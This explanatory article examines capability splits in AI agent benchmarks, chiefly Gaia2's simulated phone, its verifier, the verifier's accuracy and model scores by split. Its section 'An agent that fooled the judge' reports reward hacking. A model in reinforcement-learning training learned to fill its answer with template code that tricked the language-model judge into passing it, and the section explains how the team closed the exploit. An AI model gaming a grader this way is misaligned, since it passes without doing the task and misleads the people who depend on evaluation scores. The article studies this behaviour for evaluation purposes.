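# Testing tool-using AI agents on noise, ambiguity, time pressure and collaboration: what scores by capability can and cannot show

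## What is a capability split, and why do agent benchmarks use them?

A benchmark for AI models is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A capability split is a group of those tasks named after an ability, such as searching, handling unclear requests or acting on time. Each split has its own score, so readers can see which kinds of task a model does well or badly. The fullest example is Gaia2, which Meta released in September 2025 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. It has 1,120 tasks on a simulated smartphone, divided into seven splits. Reporting a low score on its time split is easier than working out whether the score means the model is bad at keeping time.

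### Agents and harnesses

In this literature, an agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model writes a line or two of reasoning and then a tool call, which is a structured request to an app or program, such as "send this email". The app runs the request and returns a result, the model reads it, and the loop repeats until the task is finished. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) calls the three steps thought, action and observation.

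*ARE* (Meta Superintelligence Labs, 2025), the paper on the software platform beneath Gaia2, illustrates the loop with a scenario in which a user asks the agent to get the family's streaming password from the user's mother. The agent might think that it needs to find the right conversation. Its tool call opens the Chats app, and the result is a list of messages. On a later pass through the loop, it messages the mother, and then it tells the user that it has asked. The user now asks it to send the password to the father as soon as it arrives. The agent starts looking in Chats, where it had asked, but the mother replies by email. A notification of that email appears in the agent's context, the text that the model reads before each step. The agent therefore stops searching Chats, opens the email, forwards the password and reports back to the user.

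A language model by itself only produces text. The harness (some papers say "scaffold") is the software around it that writes the prompt, passes on the tool calls and manages the context. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, count the harness as part of what an evaluation tests, since a restrictive one can hold back a good model. Some leaderboards already report results for a harness and model together, as *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) does for every score.

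### Three ways to count a pass

Language models give different outputs on different runs, so evaluators usually run each task several times. If a model solves a task in two of three attempts, its pass@1, the share of single attempts that succeed, is two thirds. Its pass@3 is 1 because at least one attempt succeeded, and its pass-all-3 is 0 because not all of them did. Averaging over tasks gives the score for a split or for the whole benchmark. Gaia2 reports pass@1 from three runs of each scenario.

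Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced the pass-all measure, which they write as pass^k. They had customer service in mind, where an agent that succeeds two times in three is not much use. If a model attempts a task *n* times and succeeds *c* times, their estimates for that task are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}, \qquad \text{pass-all-}k = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

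The formulas count groups of attempts. If two of three attempts succeed, only one of the three possible pairs contains two successes, so pass-all-2 is one third. Every pair contains at least one success, so pass@2 is 1.

The gap between the measures can be very wide. In El Filali and Bedar's example, an agent with a 70% chance of success on each attempt has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts and a 34.3% chance of succeeding all three times. This calculation assumes independent attempts at a single task. Over a whole benchmark, the gap also depends on how the successes are spread across tasks. A model that always solves 70% of the tasks and never solves the rest scores 70% on all three measures. The 2024 results on τ-bench fall between these two cases. GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt and about 25% of them eight times out of eight.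 If it had had the same 61% chance on every task, it would have succeeded eight times in a row only about 2% of the time, so it must have solved many of the tasks almost every time.

### From one final answer to many categories

The first GAIA benchmark split its questions by difficulty, not by capability. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) has 466 questions with short factual answers, such as the enrolment figure of a particular clinical trial on a government website, and grades only the final answer, by near-exact match. Its three levels are based on how many steps and tools the human annotators needed. Level 1 takes at most one tool and about five steps, while level 3 may take any number of either. In 2023, human respondents got 92% right and GPT-4 with plugins got 15%. By the autumn of 2025, the best pairing of harness and model in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* had reached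 64.8% on the 165 public questions, and *Gaia2 and ARE* (2025), Hugging Face's launch post for the successor, described the easiest levels as too easy.

Mialon and colleagues tallied broad requirements such as web browsing and coding. They considered a finer breakdown but decided against it, because agents can solve most of the questions with different combinations of abilities. For example, one model might look up a fact on the web while another learned it in training, and both would answer correctly. Anyone who names a group of tasks after an ability has to address this objection, whether the tasks are questions or involve tools.

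Other benchmark developers divided their tasks more finely. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) first divided them by the form of the tool call. Some tasks need one call, a choice among several functions, or several calls in parallel. In others, no available function fits, so the model should abstain. Later versions added conversations over several turns. According to *Arabic Prompts with English Tools* (2026), "Miss Func" covers conversations in which the function the user needs is unavailable, and "Miss Param" covers those in which the model must ask for a missing detail. Version 4 adds web search and memory. EvalScope's *bfcl v4*, a documentation page for a testing toolkit, lists the weights in the overall score as 40% for the agentic tasks, 30% for multi-turn conversation, and 10% each for calls on user-contributed prompts, calls on other prompts, and abstaining.

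Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) found in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* that the best models of the time excelled at single-turn calls, but memory and long-horizon reasoning remained open problems. Researchers were still using version 4 in October 2026. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) includes it because a model can score near the maximum on the simpler single calls and still fail the multi-turn categories. The public leaderboard seems less active. It was last updated on 12 April 2026, according to the third-party tracker LLM Reference, which lists a best score of 77.5.

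Apple's *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,032 scenarios built around 34 tools and labelled by the kind of difficulty they pose. In "state dependency" scenarios, one tool works only after another has changed a setting, as when a text message fails because mobile service is off. "Canonicalization" scenarios require the agent to turn everyday wording such as "this Friday" into the form a tool accepts. "Insufficient information" scenarios lack a necessary tool, and the agent should recognise that it cannot finish. Other labels separate scenarios with one tool call from those with many, and scenarios with one user message from those with several. Further variants add distracting tools or scramble the tools' descriptions. GPT-4o had the highest average score in 2024, 73.0 out of 100, but that result is now dated. Researchers still use ToolSandbox, sometimes only in part.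 *Agent-Reflex*, for example, uses a subset of 200 tasks.

τ-bench divides its tasks by line of business, with 115 in retail and 50 in airline booking. A second language model plays the customer, the agent has to follow a written company policy, and the grading program compares the final database with the correct one. In 2024 GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. That gap does not name an ability. Yao and colleagues describe the airline policy as the more complex of the two, with special rules on baggage, membership tiers and payment, so the lower score may come from reasoning over rules, from keeping track of a longer policy, or from both. The successor, τ²-bench, added 114 telecom tasks in which, as *MUA-RL* (2025) explains, the user can call tools too and the agent has to guide the user through them.

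By late 2026 the τ-bench family was falling out of use as a test of the strongest models. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, lists τ²-Bench Telecom and τ³-Banking as legacy evaluations. Version 5.0 of the firm's index instead uses newer agent tests, including AutomationBench-AA for office workflows and Terminal-Bench 4.0 for command-line work, and groups them by field of work, not by ability. *J-tau* (2026), which introduces a Japanese version of τ-bench, reports that some tasks are unsolvable or have no single correct outcome even after revisions, and that the method of combining scores makes some models look better than they are.

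### What Gaia2 added

Froger and colleagues note that in nearly all of these benchmarks, the environment changes only when the agent acts. *ARE* points out that the simulated world waits while the agent works in both τ-bench and SWE-bench (whose tasks are real software bugs). No messages arrive and no deadlines pass partway through a task. Such benchmarks cannot show whether an agent would notice a cancelled booking or act in time. In Gaia2, the clock keeps running while the model generates text, and events such as a friend's reply happen on their own schedule. Agents in Gaia2 also change things, whereas GAIA's questions only required them to find information.

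Five of the seven splits are core splits, each with 160 scenarios that people wrote for it. The other two are augmentation splits, which add 320 scenarios that the developers made by altering Gaia2-mini, a subset of 160 core scenarios.

| Split | Example request | What the scenario adds |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Make every contact aged 24 or younger one year older. | Many changes, sometimes in a fixed order |
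| Search | Which city do most of my friends live in? | Many look-ups across several apps |
| Ambiguity | Put an hour of yoga in my calendar at 6 p.m. on six given days, and ask me about any conflict. | A request that is contradictory, impossible or open to several readings |
| Adaptability | Arrange to view a property with my friend Kaida; if she suggests another one or another time, change the plan. | An event that follows from the agent's own actions |
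| Time | Ask today's colleagues who is ordering the cab; if nobody answers within three minutes, order one. | A moment at which the agent must act |
| Noise | The adaptability request above | Random tool failures and irrelevant messages |
| Agent-to-agent | The search request above | Other agents in place of the Contacts and Chats apps |

In every split a program called the verifier decides whether the agent passed.

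### What splits promise

A total score shows how often an agent fails, and splits by capability are meant to show where. Froger and colleagues want them to allow "clear failure-mode attribution". The older ToolSandbox benchmark gives an example. In its 2024 results, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo had nearly the same average, 64.3 and 65.6, but on state dependency GPT-4 scored only 69.2 against 82.6 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Lu and colleagues traced this gap to a problem that developers can address. Larger models tended to issue several calls at once even when one depended on another. For instance, a model would switch on mobile service and send a message in the same step, so the message failed.

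Splits can also show when training improves one capability but worsens another. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports BFCL scores before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples. After fine-tuning on a cleaned set of examples, multi-turn accuracy rose from 21.9% to 26.6%, but the share of cases in which the model correctly called no tool because none fitted fell from 88.8% to 75.0% on one set of prompts and from 81.1% to 74.4% on another. An average over all the categories would have hidden both the gain and the loss by combining them.

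Hugging Face claimed in its launch post for Gaia2 that the best models of September 2025 already did well on execution and search, but that these scores were "not a good proxy" for performance on tasks closer to the real world, meaning splits such as ambiguity, adaptability and noise. The results do show that scores differ between splits, but the idea that the lower-scoring splits are also closer to real use is an assumption about the tasks that the scores cannot establish.

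### Three readings of a split score

Suppose a model passes 80 of the 160 ambiguity scenarios. People can interpret this 50% score in three ways, and each interpretation needs its own evidence.

The score can be read as a description of what happened, such as that this model, in this harness, passed half of these scenarios. That description is reliable if the verifier marks results correctly and repeated runs agree. It is enough for a developer who wants to know whether last week's change broke something.

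The same 50% can also be read as a measure of a distinct ability, which is how good the model is at noticing that a request is unclear and asking about it. That reading holds only if the model fails mainly because it lacks the ability and passes mainly because it has it. ToolSandbox provided an early example of scores that don't meet this condition. On insufficient information tasks, where the agent should recognise that it cannot finish, Mistral-7B scored 76.8 and GPT-4o only 42.0, although their overall averages were 29.8 and 73.0. Mistral-7B had not recognised that information was missing. It often failed to issue any tool calls, so it seldom made the forbidden ones, and ToolSandbox called the high scores a side effect. The 76.8 correctly described the model's results on these tasks but was almost worthless as a measure of its ability to recognise insufficient information.

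The Gaia2 paper only partly supports reading each split as a measure of one capability. Annotators had to design scenarios that "isolate and stress a single capability at a time", but the paper also describes the core splits as dominant "flavors" rather than strictly separate dimensions, since a time task often needs search and execution too. The team tried scenarios that deliberately combined three or more capabilities, but dropped them as unnatural. El Filali and Bedar consider measuring abilities the most fragile use of evaluation in general, because no accepted framework defines abilities such as reasoning, even in humans.

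A capability score can be read as a forecast of how an agent will behave outside the benchmark. On this reading, an agent that passes more ambiguity scenarios on a simulated phone will also ask better questions in a company's booking system. Someone choosing a model for a job needs the score to work as a forecast, but only results from outside the benchmark can support reading it that way. The forecast can hold even if the splits don't measure separate abilities. If one general skill lies behind all seven scores, the search score might predict how an agent copes with failing tools about as well as the noise score does.

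## How does Gaia2 run a task and decide whether the agent passed?

A Gaia2 score is only as good as the verifier's marking, even when read simply as a description of what happened. The verifier compares the changes an agent made on a simulated phone with a solution that people wrote in advance. It applies its rules accurately, but the rules are strict and probably lower scores more on some splits than on others.

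### The simulated phone

Gaia2 runs on ARE (Agents Research Environments), Meta's open-source simulation platform. Gaia2 uses a simulated smartphone with 12 apps, including Emails, Calendar, Contacts, Shopping, Cabs and two messaging apps, Messages and Chats. The apps have 101 tools in total, and ARE labels each one as read or write. Read actions, such as searching the inbox, only look something up, while write actions, such as sending an email, change the state of the phone.

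The benchmark has ten of these phones, which *ARE* calls universes. They have the same apps but belong to different fictional people, such as a retired French physics professor or a Chinese professional athlete. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, wrote most of the emails, chats and calendar entries. It started from the contacts, so that someone who sends an email also appears in the address book. The contents of a phone aren't fully consistent, so a message may mention a photo that isn't there.

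Each universe holds about 400,000 tokens of text (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write), or about 800,000 with the data structure around it. Froger and colleagues allowed contexts as small as 128,000 tokens in their tests. A model with a context of that size can't load the whole universe at the start, so it has to find what it needs through the tools. If the results overflow its context, it fails the scenario.

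ARE logs everything that happens on the phone as a timestamped event, including the agent's tool calls, the user's request and a friend's reply. Annotators, who write the scenarios, arrange these events in a dependency graph. Each event can happen only after all the events it depends on, either immediately or after a set delay. Events on separate branches can happen at the same time. With the same starting state and random seed, the simulation responds the same way every time, so differences between two runs come from the agent.

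ARE has three notification levels. At the low level, the agent is notified only of messages from the user. The medium level, which is Gaia2's default, adds events such as new emails, chat messages, cancelled rides and calendar changes made by other people. The high level also includes background events, such as new products in the shop. An agent that gets no notification can still check the inbox.

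A turn begins when the user's request or some other event reaches the agent, and it ends when the agent sends the user a message. During a turn, ARE freezes the simulation while it waits for the model and then moves the clock forward by the time the response took, so the situation may have changed by the time a slow model acts. Server outages and rate limits therefore don't count against the model. Between turns the clock stops. If the agent waits for something, the simulation skips from event to event, so a scenario that covers hours can finish in minutes.

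The standard harness allows one tool call per step. A run ends when the verifier returns a verdict, the agent has used 200 steps, the agent's context overflows, or time runs out.

### Writing the scenarios

People wrote the 800 core scenarios and their solutions. The developers made another 320 scenarios for the noise and agent-to-agent splits by altering Gaia2-mini. These needed no new solutions because the verifier checks only what changes on the phone. For example, the city where most of the user's friends live is the same whether the agent searches Contacts itself or asks another agent to do it.

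The overall score is the average of the seven splits, so each Gaia2-mini scenario counts towards it in three versions. Some researchers run only part of the full set. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), for example, uses 128 scenarios from the mini subset with ARE's own validation, so its Gaia2 score covers a different set of tasks from a score on all 1,120 scenarios.

For each scenario, an annotator writes the user's request and the oracle actions, the smallest set of write actions that fulfills the request. A second and a third annotator each solve the request without seeing the earlier solutions. A fourth compares the three solutions and can reject the scenario or make the request more specific. The annotators have to word the request so that only one set of write actions solves it, because the verifier accepts no other.

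The researchers also ran models on the finished scenarios. A scenario was probably too easy if every attempt succeeded, and might be impossible or badly specified if every attempt failed. *ARE* reports that this check found several broken scenarios that the annotators had missed. Froger and colleagues also say that an average human annotator can solve every task, so a low model score shouldn't be attributed to impossible requests.

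### One execution request, check by check

For example, a user might ask the agent to make every contact aged 24 or younger one year older. If the phone has four such contacts, aged 19, 22, 23 and 24, the oracle actions are four edits to contacts and one message telling the user that the job is done.

The agent first has to find these people. It can list the contacts, search them, open the same entry five times or look through the calendar unnecessarily. These are all read actions, which the verifier doesn't grade. Froger and colleagues explained in their ICLR talk in April 2026 that agents explore and backtrack, and that penalising exploration would limit their autonomy.

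The verifier first counts how often the agent used each write tool. The counts must equal those in the oracle actions, so this task requires exactly four contact edits and one message to the user. An agent that misses the 19-year-old makes too few edits and fails at once. An agent also fails at this step if it forgets which contacts it has edited, lists them again halfway through, sees that the 22-year-old is now 23 and still under the limit, and makes an extra edit to add another year.

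If the counts match, the verifier goes through the oracle actions in dependency-graph order and tries to match each one to an agent action. One of its two kinds of comparison requires exact values, such as the contact's identifier and new age. If the agent made four edits but changed a 26-year-old's contact instead of the 24-year-old's, the counts match but the identifiers don't, so the agent fails.

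Gaia2 compares free text more loosely, because the same message can be worded in many ways. A second language model, the judge, reads the user's request and decides whether the agent's text is equivalent to the annotator's. The judge's instructions vary by tool, and those for emails include a check of the signature. Annotators had to keep the expected messages short and neutral in tone to make the comparison easier.

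The verifier also checks the order of dependent actions. The four edits don't depend on one another, so the agent can make them in any order. If the user had instead asked the agent to book a cab and then send the booking to two friends, the agent could send the two messages in either order, but only after booking the cab. The agent's actions form a single sequence, so the verifier only needs to confirm that everything an action depends on has been matched to an earlier action in that sequence.

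The verifier checks timing when an oracle action has a set delay, as in the time split, and accepts actions within a window of several seconds. Timing doesn't affect the result for this request. In scenarios with several turns, the verifier runs after each turn.

Finally, every oracle action must have a match. The agent gets no partial credit, so three correct edits out of four score the same as none. An agent can therefore make few mistakes on individual steps and still fail many long scenarios. One execution scenario in *ARE* needs nine write actions. An agent that got each one right 95% of the time, independently, would pass only 63% of the time, since 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.63.

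### A search question has only one gradable action

In Search scenarios, the agent makes many read actions across several apps and only one write action, the message with its answer. In the full version of the question about friends' cities, a friend is any contact with whom the user has a one-to-one conversation in Chats, and a tie goes to the city that comes first alphabetically. The agent has to find the friends in Chats, look up each one in Contacts, count the cities and report one city.

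Search scenarios need almost none of the checks used for execution scenarios. The count check requires one message, and the judge decides whether the answer matches the annotator's. There are no contact identifiers to compare and no order of actions to check. This is close to how the first GAIA benchmark worked, except that the information is on a simulated phone instead of the open web. Gaia2's guidelines call for concise answers that are easy to check and need no complicated calculation.

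The verifier cannot detect how the agent got its answer, so an agent that looks up only half the friends passes if it happens to name the right city. This seems a modest problem when there are many possible answers, but a pass on search is still evidence only about the answer, not about how the agent searched. *ARE* reports that annotators soon struggled to write search questions that the best models of 2025 couldn't solve.

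### How accurate is the verifier?

Froger and colleagues tested the verifier on 450 runs by agents built on several models. People had labelled each run as a success or a failure. For comparison, the researchers also gave the judge model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, all the agent's actions and all the criteria in one prompt and asked it for a verdict.

| Grader | Agreement | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
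| Gaia2's verifier | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Plain language-model judge | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.83 |

Agreement is the share of runs on which the grader and the label match. Precision is the share of runs passed by the grader that were also labelled as passes, and recall is the share of runs labelled as passes that the grader passed. The plain judge was too lenient, and its precision of 0.53 means that nearly half the runs it passed were labelled failures. The verifier avoids most of these false passes by using ordinary code to check counts, identifiers and order, and by giving the judge one short comparison at a time. Replacing Llama with Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the judge inside the verifier changed little. Both gave 0.96 agreement, 0.98 precision and 0.89 recall, using prompts that the team had tuned for Llama.

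A second check, in August 2026, looks less favourable. Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) translated four of the splits into ten languages for *OMNILINGUALGAIA2* and needed to know whether the verifier would still work. They first tested it in English on 414 hand-labelled runs from Gaia2's original calibration set. The verifier agreed with the human majority on about 88% of runs in all four combinations of two judge models and two sets of prompts.

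They also reported Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance. Two graders who each fail most runs will often agree even if neither looks at the runs. Kappa subtracts that expected agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader passes a run. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Kappa was between 0.71 and 0.73 over all 414 runs, and at least 0.93 on the 153 runs that involved the language-model judge.

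The published rates for the combination that Caciolai and colleagues chose for their own leaderboard are precise enough to work back to the number of runs:

| | Verifier passed | Verifier failed |
|---|---|---|
| Humans passed | 100 | 45 |
| Humans failed | 2 | 267 |

The verifier passed 102 runs (24.6%), and the humans passed 145 (35.0%). By chance, both would pass 8.6% of runs and both would fail 49.0%, so they would agree on 57.6%. They actually agreed on 88.6%, so kappa is (0.886 − 0.576) / (1 − 0.576), or 0.73.

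Most of the verifier's errors were runs it failed but the humans passed. It failed 45 of the 145 runs that the humans passed, a recall of 0.69, compared with 0.95 in the first test. When it passed a run, the humans nearly always agreed, and its precision of 0.98 is close to the first test's 0.99. The first test's figures would give a kappa of roughly 0.95, so the gap between the two tests isn't just due to kappa being a harsher measure than raw agreement.

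The judge isn't responsible for those 45 runs. Caciolai and colleagues' group of 153 runs contains the runs that passed and those that failed because of the judge's objection. The verifier and the humans disagreed on only two runs in this group, and the verifier was more lenient on both. All 45 were therefore among the remaining 261 runs, most of which failed on a fixed rule, such as a wrong count, a wrong value or a timeout. The kappa of 0.93 or more is good evidence that the judge is reliable, but weak evidence about the verifier as a whole, because the group excludes runs that failed on a fixed rule.

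The two results may differ because the people labelling the runs were judging different things. According to *ARE*, people labelled the 450 runs with the "expected verifier outcome". Someone predicting that outcome will fail a run with one edit too many, as the rules require, but someone judging whether the agent did the job may well pass it. If the second check used labels of this latter kind, both results could be right. The program would apply its rules almost perfectly, but those rules would reject nearly a third of the work that people accept.

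The human labels may also contribute to the gap. On the adaptability and time runs that more than one person labelled, kappa between the labellers was only 0.33 and 0.10, respectively. Each run in the other three splits had a single label, so agreement there is unknown. Caciolai and colleagues describe their labels as an imperfect reference. Having several people label each run twice, once by the verifier's rules and once by whether the user got what they asked for, would show how much of the gap comes from each source.

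Agreement also differs between splits. With the combination in the table above, kappa was 1.00 on search, 0.80 on ambiguity and 0.64 on execution. It was 0 on adaptability and time because the verifier passed no runs there, which forces kappa to 0 even when raw agreement is high. The judge decided every failure on search but only one of the 65 on execution, so the two splits are in effect graded differently. A search agent also has only one write action to make, while an execution agent may have nine or more and so has more chances to break the count rule. Some of the difference between a model's search and execution scores could therefore come from the grading.

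The choice of judge model matters much less. Caciolai and colleagues replaced Llama with GPT-OSS-120B, which Gaia2's reference software now also uses, and rewrote the prompts. Together, these changes altered three of 462 verdicts.

### An agent that fooled the judge

The verifier's judge is most vulnerable in search scenarios, where a single message determines the result. Froger and colleagues discovered this when they used an early version of the verifier for reinforcement learning, training in which a model tries many actions and gets better at whatever earns a reward. In this case, the model earned a reward for passing.

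In one example, the judge passed a message that contained no answer. The agent had to find the contact with whom the user had the most calendar events. It wrote that it had looked at the calendar and could now count the events, but under a heading for the most common contact it put a long tangle of template code instead of a name. A program normally runs such code to fill in a web page or a form letter, following instructions such as "if there are two attendees, insert the second", but nothing was going to run it here.

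The agent learned this trick during training, putting more and more complicated code in its messages because the messages that confused the judge earned the reward. The team then made the judge also check the general style of each message, whatever the task. In follow-up experiments this stopped the exploit, and the team saw no further cheating.

That is reassuring about this exploit, but the style check covers a weakness the researchers had already seen, and a longer training run or a more capable model might find another. The same trick would have gained much less on execution tasks, because an agent that sends nonsense to the user still has to make every contact edit correctly. The Gaia2 verifier is also available for training, so some future models may have been trained against the same judge. For those models, reading a sample of the passing search messages would be a useful check before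 trusting the score.

### What strict matching costs

The verifier assumes that no two write actions are interchangeable. *ARE* gives the example of an agent that fails because it sends the right message through Messages when the annotator used Chats. This is fair if the user asked for Chats, but if the user only said "message Kaida", the failure would reflect the annotator's choice of app and not the agent's ability. The annotation process should catch many of these cases, because two other people solve each request independently and one of them may well pick the other app.

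It is much less likely to catch problems with extra actions, because all three annotators write minimal solutions, which never include a slip and its correction. Caciolai and colleagues asked three linguists to review runs of Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 scenarios and found several that failed because of harmless slips. In one, the agent created a calendar event, noticed that it had left out a guest, deleted the event and created it again correctly. The calendar ended up as the user wanted, but the run failed because the number of actions was wrong. In another, the agent had to save 13 apartments and saved one of them twice. The second save changed nothing, but the run failed because the verifier counted 14 saves.

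The count rule can also lower a split's score even when the agent shows the ability the split is supposed to test. In one ambiguity scenario, the agent noticed the problem with the request and asked the user about it. Several runs, including one of the three in English, still failed because the agent had made six saves where the oracle actions had one.

There is a reasonable argument for the strict rule. Checking only the final state, as τ-bench does, would pass all of these runs, but it would also pass an agent that deletes the wrong file and then restores it, or one that puts an event in the wrong place and moves it after the guests have seen it. In their ICLR talk, Froger and colleagues called this "destroy and repair" behaviour and argued that a benchmark shouldn't approve it. Users would probably agree when the mistake could have been permanent or when it affects other people, such as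 a guest who gets an invitation, a cancellation and a second invitation.

The same argument doesn't work for an apartment saved twice. The verifier treats the two cases alike because it counts write actions regardless of their effects. A more selective rule could let agents repeat actions that have no further effect and keep the exact count for messages, purchases and deletions. Someone would then have to classify each write tool, and the results would no longer be comparable with earlier scores.

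Until the rule changes, developers can look at which check rejected each failed run. Caciolai and colleagues did this for three of their models, separating wrong counts from wrong values, rejected text and timeouts. An agent that scores 60% on execution because it edits the wrong contacts needs different fixes from one that scores 60% because it edits the right contacts twice.

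## Which models score well on which splits?

In September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 had the highest overall score on Gaia2, but it failed every attempt in the time split and trailed Anthropic's Claude on two other splits. By August 2026, a newer Claude model led on all four splits that researchers retested, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had nearly caught up on search. The 2025 and 2026 scores come from different set-ups, so it is much safer to compare scores within a year than between years.

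### The 2025 starting point

The table gives pass@1 in percent for seven of the 16 entries on Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard*. Meta ran the first models itself. "High" is a setting for reasoning effort, which is how much text the model writes for itself before it acts.

| Model | Execution | Search | Ambiguity | Adaptability | Time | Noise | Agent-to-agent | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
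| GPT-5 (high) | 69.2 | 79.6 | 51.9 | 40.4 | 0.0 | 35.4 | 17.9 | 42.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking | 62.1 | 60.6 | 27.3 | 42.1 | 8.5 | 31.2 | 32.5 | 37.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2 | 57.7 | 18.1 | 17.5 | 7.3 | 20.4 | 20.4 | 25.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Terminus | 43.1 | 34.4 | 13.1 | 32.5 | 1.9 | 17.5 | 19.4 | 23.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 34.2 | 36.0 | 8.3 | 24.0 | 0.8 | 18.8 | 18.3 | 20.1 |
| Grok-4 | 8.8 | 57.5 | 9.4 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 15.6 | 14.4 | 15.7 |
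| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.8 | 14.4 | 2.1 | 5.0 | 1.2 | 6.2 | 9.2 | 7.4 |

GPT-5 (high) came first on execution, search, ambiguity and noise. Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking came first on the other three, though by less than two points on adaptability.

The overall score weights all seven splits equally, so the ranking depends on which splits the benchmark contains. GPT-5 leads mainly because it beat Claude by 19.0 points on search and 24.6 on ambiguity. Claude averages 35.3 over the other five splits, compared with 32.6 for GPT-5. A developer whose users give clear instructions and seldom ask for information would have had a reason to choose Claude, even though it ranked second overall.

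Grok-4 has the most uneven profile. It almost matched Gemini 2.5 Pro on search but scored below Llama 4 Maverick, a much weaker model overall, on execution. *ARE* attributes this to specialisation, since Grok-4 is one of several models behind "deep research" products, which search the web at length and write up what they find. Failed requests may also account for some of Grok-4's failures. Froger and colleagues often got empty responses from the online service that runs the model, and they say this made its results vary a lot.

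The best model failed about three in ten execution attempts and one in five search attempts, so Froger and colleagues were generous in concluding that instruction-following and search were "largely solved".

### Which open model was best in 2025?

Froger and colleagues name Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as the best open model, but two versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 score higher on the leaderboard, at 21.9 and 23.1 overall against Kimi-K2's 20.1. Most of the disagreement is due to submission dates, since Kimi-K2 was in the first batch, dated 9 September 2025, and the DeepSeek models followed at the end of the month. *Gaia2 Leaderboard Update* (2025), a Hugging Face post about the second batch, ranks DeepSeek-V3.1 Terminus ahead of Kimi-K2. The 2026 conference paper includes other models from that batch but omits DeepSeek and still names Kimi-K2 as the best open model.

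DeepSeek-V3.1 Terminus did better than Kimi-K2 on execution and adaptability, where it also beat Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kimi-K2 was ahead on search and noise, but by margins too small to mean much. Neither was close to the leaders on search, where no open model scored above 36.2.

The Hugging Face post promised results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the GLM models, but the leaderboard had neither in June 2026. Its newest entry was dated 30 September 2025, and every entry came from Meta. Wizwand's *General AI Assistant tasks on GAIA 2*, a third-party list of scores, gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 an overall score of 43.7, dated December 2025. That would put it just above GPT-5 (high), but an overall score cannot show which split scores improved.

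### What reasoning effort changes

Meta tested GPT-5 at three levels of effort, and the profile changed shape as well as height.

| GPT-5 setting | Execution | Search | Ambiguity | Adaptability | Time | Noise | Agent-to-agent | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9 | 26.2 | 20.6 | 19.2 | 5.2 | 13.1 | 11.5 | 18.2 |
| Low | 52.7 | 64.2 | 39.6 | 30.2 | 2.3 | 28.3 | 24.6 | 34.6 |
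| High | 69.2 | 79.6 | 51.9 | 40.4 | 0.0 | 35.4 | 17.9 | 42.1 |

GPT-5 scores 23.9 points higher overall at high effort than at minimal effort. It scores 22 points above Kimi-K2 at high effort but below it at minimal effort, so the model name alone doesn't identify a score without the effort level.

GPT-5's search score gained the most from higher reasoning effort, roughly tripling. At minimal effort, the model scored higher on execution than on search, but the order reversed at high effort. Its agent-to-agent score peaked at low effort. Its time score fell with each increase in effort because the simulated clock runs during the model's reasoning.

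The extended-thinking versions of Claude 4 Sonnet and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B showed smaller gains. Claude rose from 34.8 to 37.8 overall and improved a little on every split. Qwen3 rose from 11.6 to 15.7 overall. About half of that gain came from search, where its score rose from 22.3 to 36.2, while its noise score fell from 10.8 to 6.9. The *Gaia2 Leaderboard Update* post says the team had expected thinking to help more with ambiguity.

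Raising a model's effort setting does not always improve its scores. In 2026, Caciolai and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 at two of its highest effort settings. In English, the higher setting raised pass@3 from 91.8 to 92.5 on execution and from 75.5 to 78.0 on ambiguity, but lowered it from 76.7 to 75.5 on adaptability. Only the search score changed by as much as five points. When they raised the largest Qwen 3.5 model from low to high effort, its pass@1 stayed within about two points on each split. GPT-5 gained between 10 and 17 points on the same four splits from the same change in effort.

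Part of the difference may come from the labels, because each developer defines its own settings and "low" on one model may allow more thinking than "low" on another. Claude's test also covered only the top of its range, where the model may already have most of the benefit of more thinking.

### The August 2026 scores

Caciolai and colleagues ran seven newer models on the original English scenarios to get a baseline for their translated benchmark. They tested four splits, leaving out time, noise and agent-to-agent. The table shows their main measure, pass@3.

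| Model | Weights | Execution | Search | Adaptability | Ambiguity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Proprietary | 88.1 | 95.6 | 75.6 | 71.6 | 82.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | Proprietary | 81.2 | 92.4 | 58.8 | 41.4 | 68.4 |
| Kimi 2.6 | Open | 73.8 | 94.3 | 55.0 | 42.8 | 66.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Open | 67.5 | 85.6 | 63.1 | 36.9 | 63.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Proprietary | 66.2 | 86.9 | 51.2 | 44.4 | 62.2 |
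| Qwen 3.6 27B | Open | 77.5 | 79.4 | 61.2 | 30.6 | 62.2 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | Open | 68.8 | 86.2 | 48.1 | 23.1 | 56.6 |

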